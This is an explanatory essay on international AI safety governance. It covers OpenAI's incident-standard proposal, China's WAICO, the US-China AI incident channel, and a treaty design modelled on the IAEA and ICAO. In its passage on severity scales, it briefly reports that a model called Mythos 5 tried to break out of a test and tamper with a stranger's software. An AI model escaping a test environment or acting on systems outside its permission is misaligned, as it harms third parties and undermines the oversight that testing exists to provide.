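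The standards would cover how much research happens inside an AI company without human involvement, and which automated processes should trigger an immediate human review. They would also set common severity levels for incidents. OpenAI wants the standards to cover incidents during testing as well as after release (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

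These are sensible subjects, and the first two cover the research that Cihon thought voluntary standards would struggle to reach. But OpenAI stressed that the standards would not be licences or "mandatory prerelease review". Each government would decide whether to write them into law. That makes the plan easier for governments to accept, but it leaves open what happens to a company that ignores the standards. The plan is still a company's proposal that no government has backed.

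### The leaders' statement

The next day, more than 20 leaders, including figures from Finland and Norway, asked for stronger measures. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they wanted mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to set safety standards.

The leaders and OpenAI wanted much the same thing on incident reports, but they differed on compulsory testing, which matters more. A UN-backed institution would have a better claim than CAISI to speak for the world, but few of the countries most likely to want one have frontier developers to regulate. The statement was not binding and did not create an institution.

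### China's organisation

Only China has got as far as a treaty. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A Chinese official said then that WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

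Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them, and Brazil also signed. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) records that more countries followed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo. A ministry spokesman quoted in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) counted 38 founding members by November, but the United States is not one of them.

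WAICO intends to work on standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. These are mostly interoperability tasks. The Foreign Ministry's summary of the agreement also includes a promise to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but it mentions no inspections, compulsory tests or penalties.

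In November China became the first country to ratify the agreement creating the organisation, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). A spokesman said that China now wanted to get the organisation running, with a focus on building AI skills and resources in poorer countries. That focus may be the organisation's main attraction, because a government with no frontier laboratory has little use for a rule about testing frontier models but may well want computers, training and a vote.

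UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This is a fair criticism of SAFA and of Hassabis's plan to start in the United States, but WAICO also has a leading country in China, which proposed it, hosts it and is by far its strongest AI power.

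### What different groups could agree on

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, written two years before these plans, compares three possible memberships. The first is the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI safety from a May 2024 summit. This group is made up of the United States and countries friendly to it. The second is the United States and China, with or without the rest of the first group. The third is global and would use the AI committee that ISO and the IEC already run, which had 39 participating countries and 26 observers in 2024.

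| Membership | Ability to keep up | Legitimacy | Expertise | Most suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, shared tests, company procedures |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Procedures that build trust, such as incident response plans |
| Global | Low | High | Low | Terminology, ways of connecting systems |

The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. Countries with similar values can agree on more, but their rules would cover fewer of the companies that matter. A release threshold set by the Seoul signatories would not bind Moonshot, the Chinese start-up whose Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. A global glossary would reach every country but prevent very few accidents.

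The paper suggests that the global group could standardise methods for working out what happens inside a model (interpretability). This example seems misplaced, because the paper also cites NIST's view that interpretability needs more basic research before anyone standardises it, and a slow committee with little AI expertise is a poor place to do that research.

The Seoul group may also agree on less than it appeared to in 2024. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the UK refused to sign the joint declaration. Most of the safety institutes would also need a new mandate and more staff before they could write standards.

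The paper identified American suspicion of China as the likely main barrier to the second group. Many in Washington think the Chinese government manipulates international organisations. The paper named the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as one possible Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes. The United States added the academy to the Entity List in March 2025, so an American expert might now need a licence to compare unpublished tests with researchers there.

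Even so, the two governments have begun to cooperate on roughly the subject the paper identified. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also scheduled talks on AI for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). They did so even though Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)).

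According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Trump and Xi would both call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Researchers normally reserve that term for systems far more capable than people, so the choice is not a promising start toward agreeing on shared definitions.

A channel is much less than a standard, but it would need a standard to work well. Before the summit, officials had discussed notifying each other when an incident reached the level of a national security risk. If an American model broke out of a test and tampered with a stranger's software, as Mythos 5 tried to do in July, American officials might consider that minor and say nothing. Chinese officials who learned of it later might then suspect a cover-up. An agreed severity scale would reduce this danger without requiring either side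 to reveal how its models work.

Several overlapping groups therefore look more likely than one body for the next few years. The United States and China could agree on when to warn each other, the safety institutes could share tests, and ISO could publish the vocabulary. The paper also favours such a division, with the institutes taking part in every group to keep the standards consistent.

### The case for a treaty

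Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, thinks this would not be enough. Huang's *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), published eight days after the signing in Shanghai, argues that separate national rules leave gaps and let developers move to the most lenient country. The design for WAICO in the essay is Huang's proposal, not the agreement its members signed.

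Huang compares four kinds of organisation. The first is an intergovernmental body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Such a body gets its authority from treaties, but its members often deadlock.

The second is a technical body such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). A country that departs from an ICAO standard must notify the organization of the difference, and Huang credits this openness for the standards' nearly universal adoption. The third is a non-governmental organisation, such as a campaign group, which can speak for people whom diplomats overlook but has no power to enforce rules. The last is a joint project such as CERN or the International Space Station, which suits a specific mission better than general regulation.

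The W3C does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It resembles a technical body such as ICAO, but its members are not states, and it has no more power over outsiders than a campaign group has.

Huang would combine all four under a treaty. Governments would first sign a general agreement and add more demanding protocols as they became willing. Expert committees would write the standards, a council would represent developers and affected communities, and a separate facility would evaluate frontier models. Huang thinks only a treaty can make standards binding on countries and give every country, including those without AI companies, an equal voice.

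The gradual approach is sensible, and the IAEA's history supports it. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and governments approved its statute less than three years later. But countries did not adopt strong inspection rules until 1997, and only after inspectors discovered that Iraq, an IAEA member, had been running a secret weapons programme. Countries might likewise sign an AI treaty quickly but take decades to become able to detect violations.

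Huang's account of aviation leaves out some of the pressure on governments to meet ICAO's standards. Since 1992 the United States has assessed whether other countries supervise their airlines according to those standards. Airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. Publicity probably encourages compliance, but so does the threat of losing American passengers.

Giving every country an equal voice is fair in principle, but it could recreate the W3C's trouble with HTML. If 150 governments outvoted the United States and China, whose companies build the leading models, those two countries could leave or decline to ratify. A treaty binds only the countries that accept it, so membership would still be voluntary, but for states rather than companies.

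### Why the web was easier

A better browser gave an army little advantage over its enemy, whereas an AI model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help an intelligence agency break into someone else's. Huang proposes leaving military AI to separate treaties, but the same model can do both jobs, and a test of its hacking ability measures its capacity for both. A government may not want a rule that limits an ability it hopes to use.

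Test results are sensitive for related reasons. If a report showed that a model can guide an amateur through making a virus, a rival government could also learn from it how advanced the model is. If the report explained how the testers got past the safeguards, it would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. Governments could share a score and keep the transcript secret, but then each would have to trust the other's testers. Anyone can run the W3C's tests, so nobody has to trust someone else's results.

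Other countries would struggle to adopt an American standard that the US government has not written down. After the government restricted access to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system, and that officials did not seem to know its requirements.

Both the United States and China now use export controls. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that is already public and access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says companies must register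 exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

If China adopts the draft in this form, a foreign tester could probably still question a Chinese model over the internet, but getting a copy of an unreleased model to examine on the tester's own computers might require permission. Some safety tests need such a copy, including those that check whether a model behaves differently when researchers alter its internal workings. An AI body would do well to ask both governments for an exemption at the start, rather than wait 13 months for one as the standards bodies did over Huawei.

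A country can order a company to stop selling a service, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If one country with a strong developer stayed outside the body, that developer's models could still spread inside every member country. Members could require large hosting sites and cloud companies to check the models they offer, but this would not stop a determined group with its own computers. A standard for open-weight models therefore has to work before release, when the developer's own government has the most influence.

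### Exporting a standard through the market

A good reply to much of this is that countries may not need to agree in advance. If a large market requires a standard, foreign companies follow it to reach the customers. Medicines are the best example. Regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan began to agree on common testing requirements in 1990. Other countries found it easier to accept the same evidence than to invent their own rules, and China's regulator joined the group in 2017. American inspectors also visit factories in China and India that make drugs for American patients. None of this required China to accept American leadership in general.

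AI standards could spread the same way. If the United States, the EU and Japan all accepted one set of tests, developers in any country would have a strong reason to take them. The tests would have to treat foreign companies fairly. A body that admitted members only by invitation would struggle to meet the WTO's principles for international standards.

The evidence from AI so far is mixed. Huang notes that the EU's data protection law reshaped privacy rules around the world because companies had to follow it to serve Europeans, but that the AI Act has not yet had a similar influence. Much of the Act does not apply yet, so it is early to judge. Companies can also keep a product out of a market with strict rules, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU.

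Market access is a particularly weak incentive between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so a Chinese standard would affect them little. Chinese developers have more to lose abroad, but American companies can download and run open models without buying anything from the developer. The US government could still require banks and hospitals to use only tested models. Moonshot would then have some reason to submit Kimi K3's successors for testing, if only to keep American companies building on them.

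None of this affects models that governments build for their own armies or intelligence services. Similarly, drug regulators can keep an unsafe vaccine off the market but have no power over a secret weapons laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for years after joining it. A standard for military AI models would need a treaty with inspections, and the United States and China would have to accept inspections of their most closely guarded systems.
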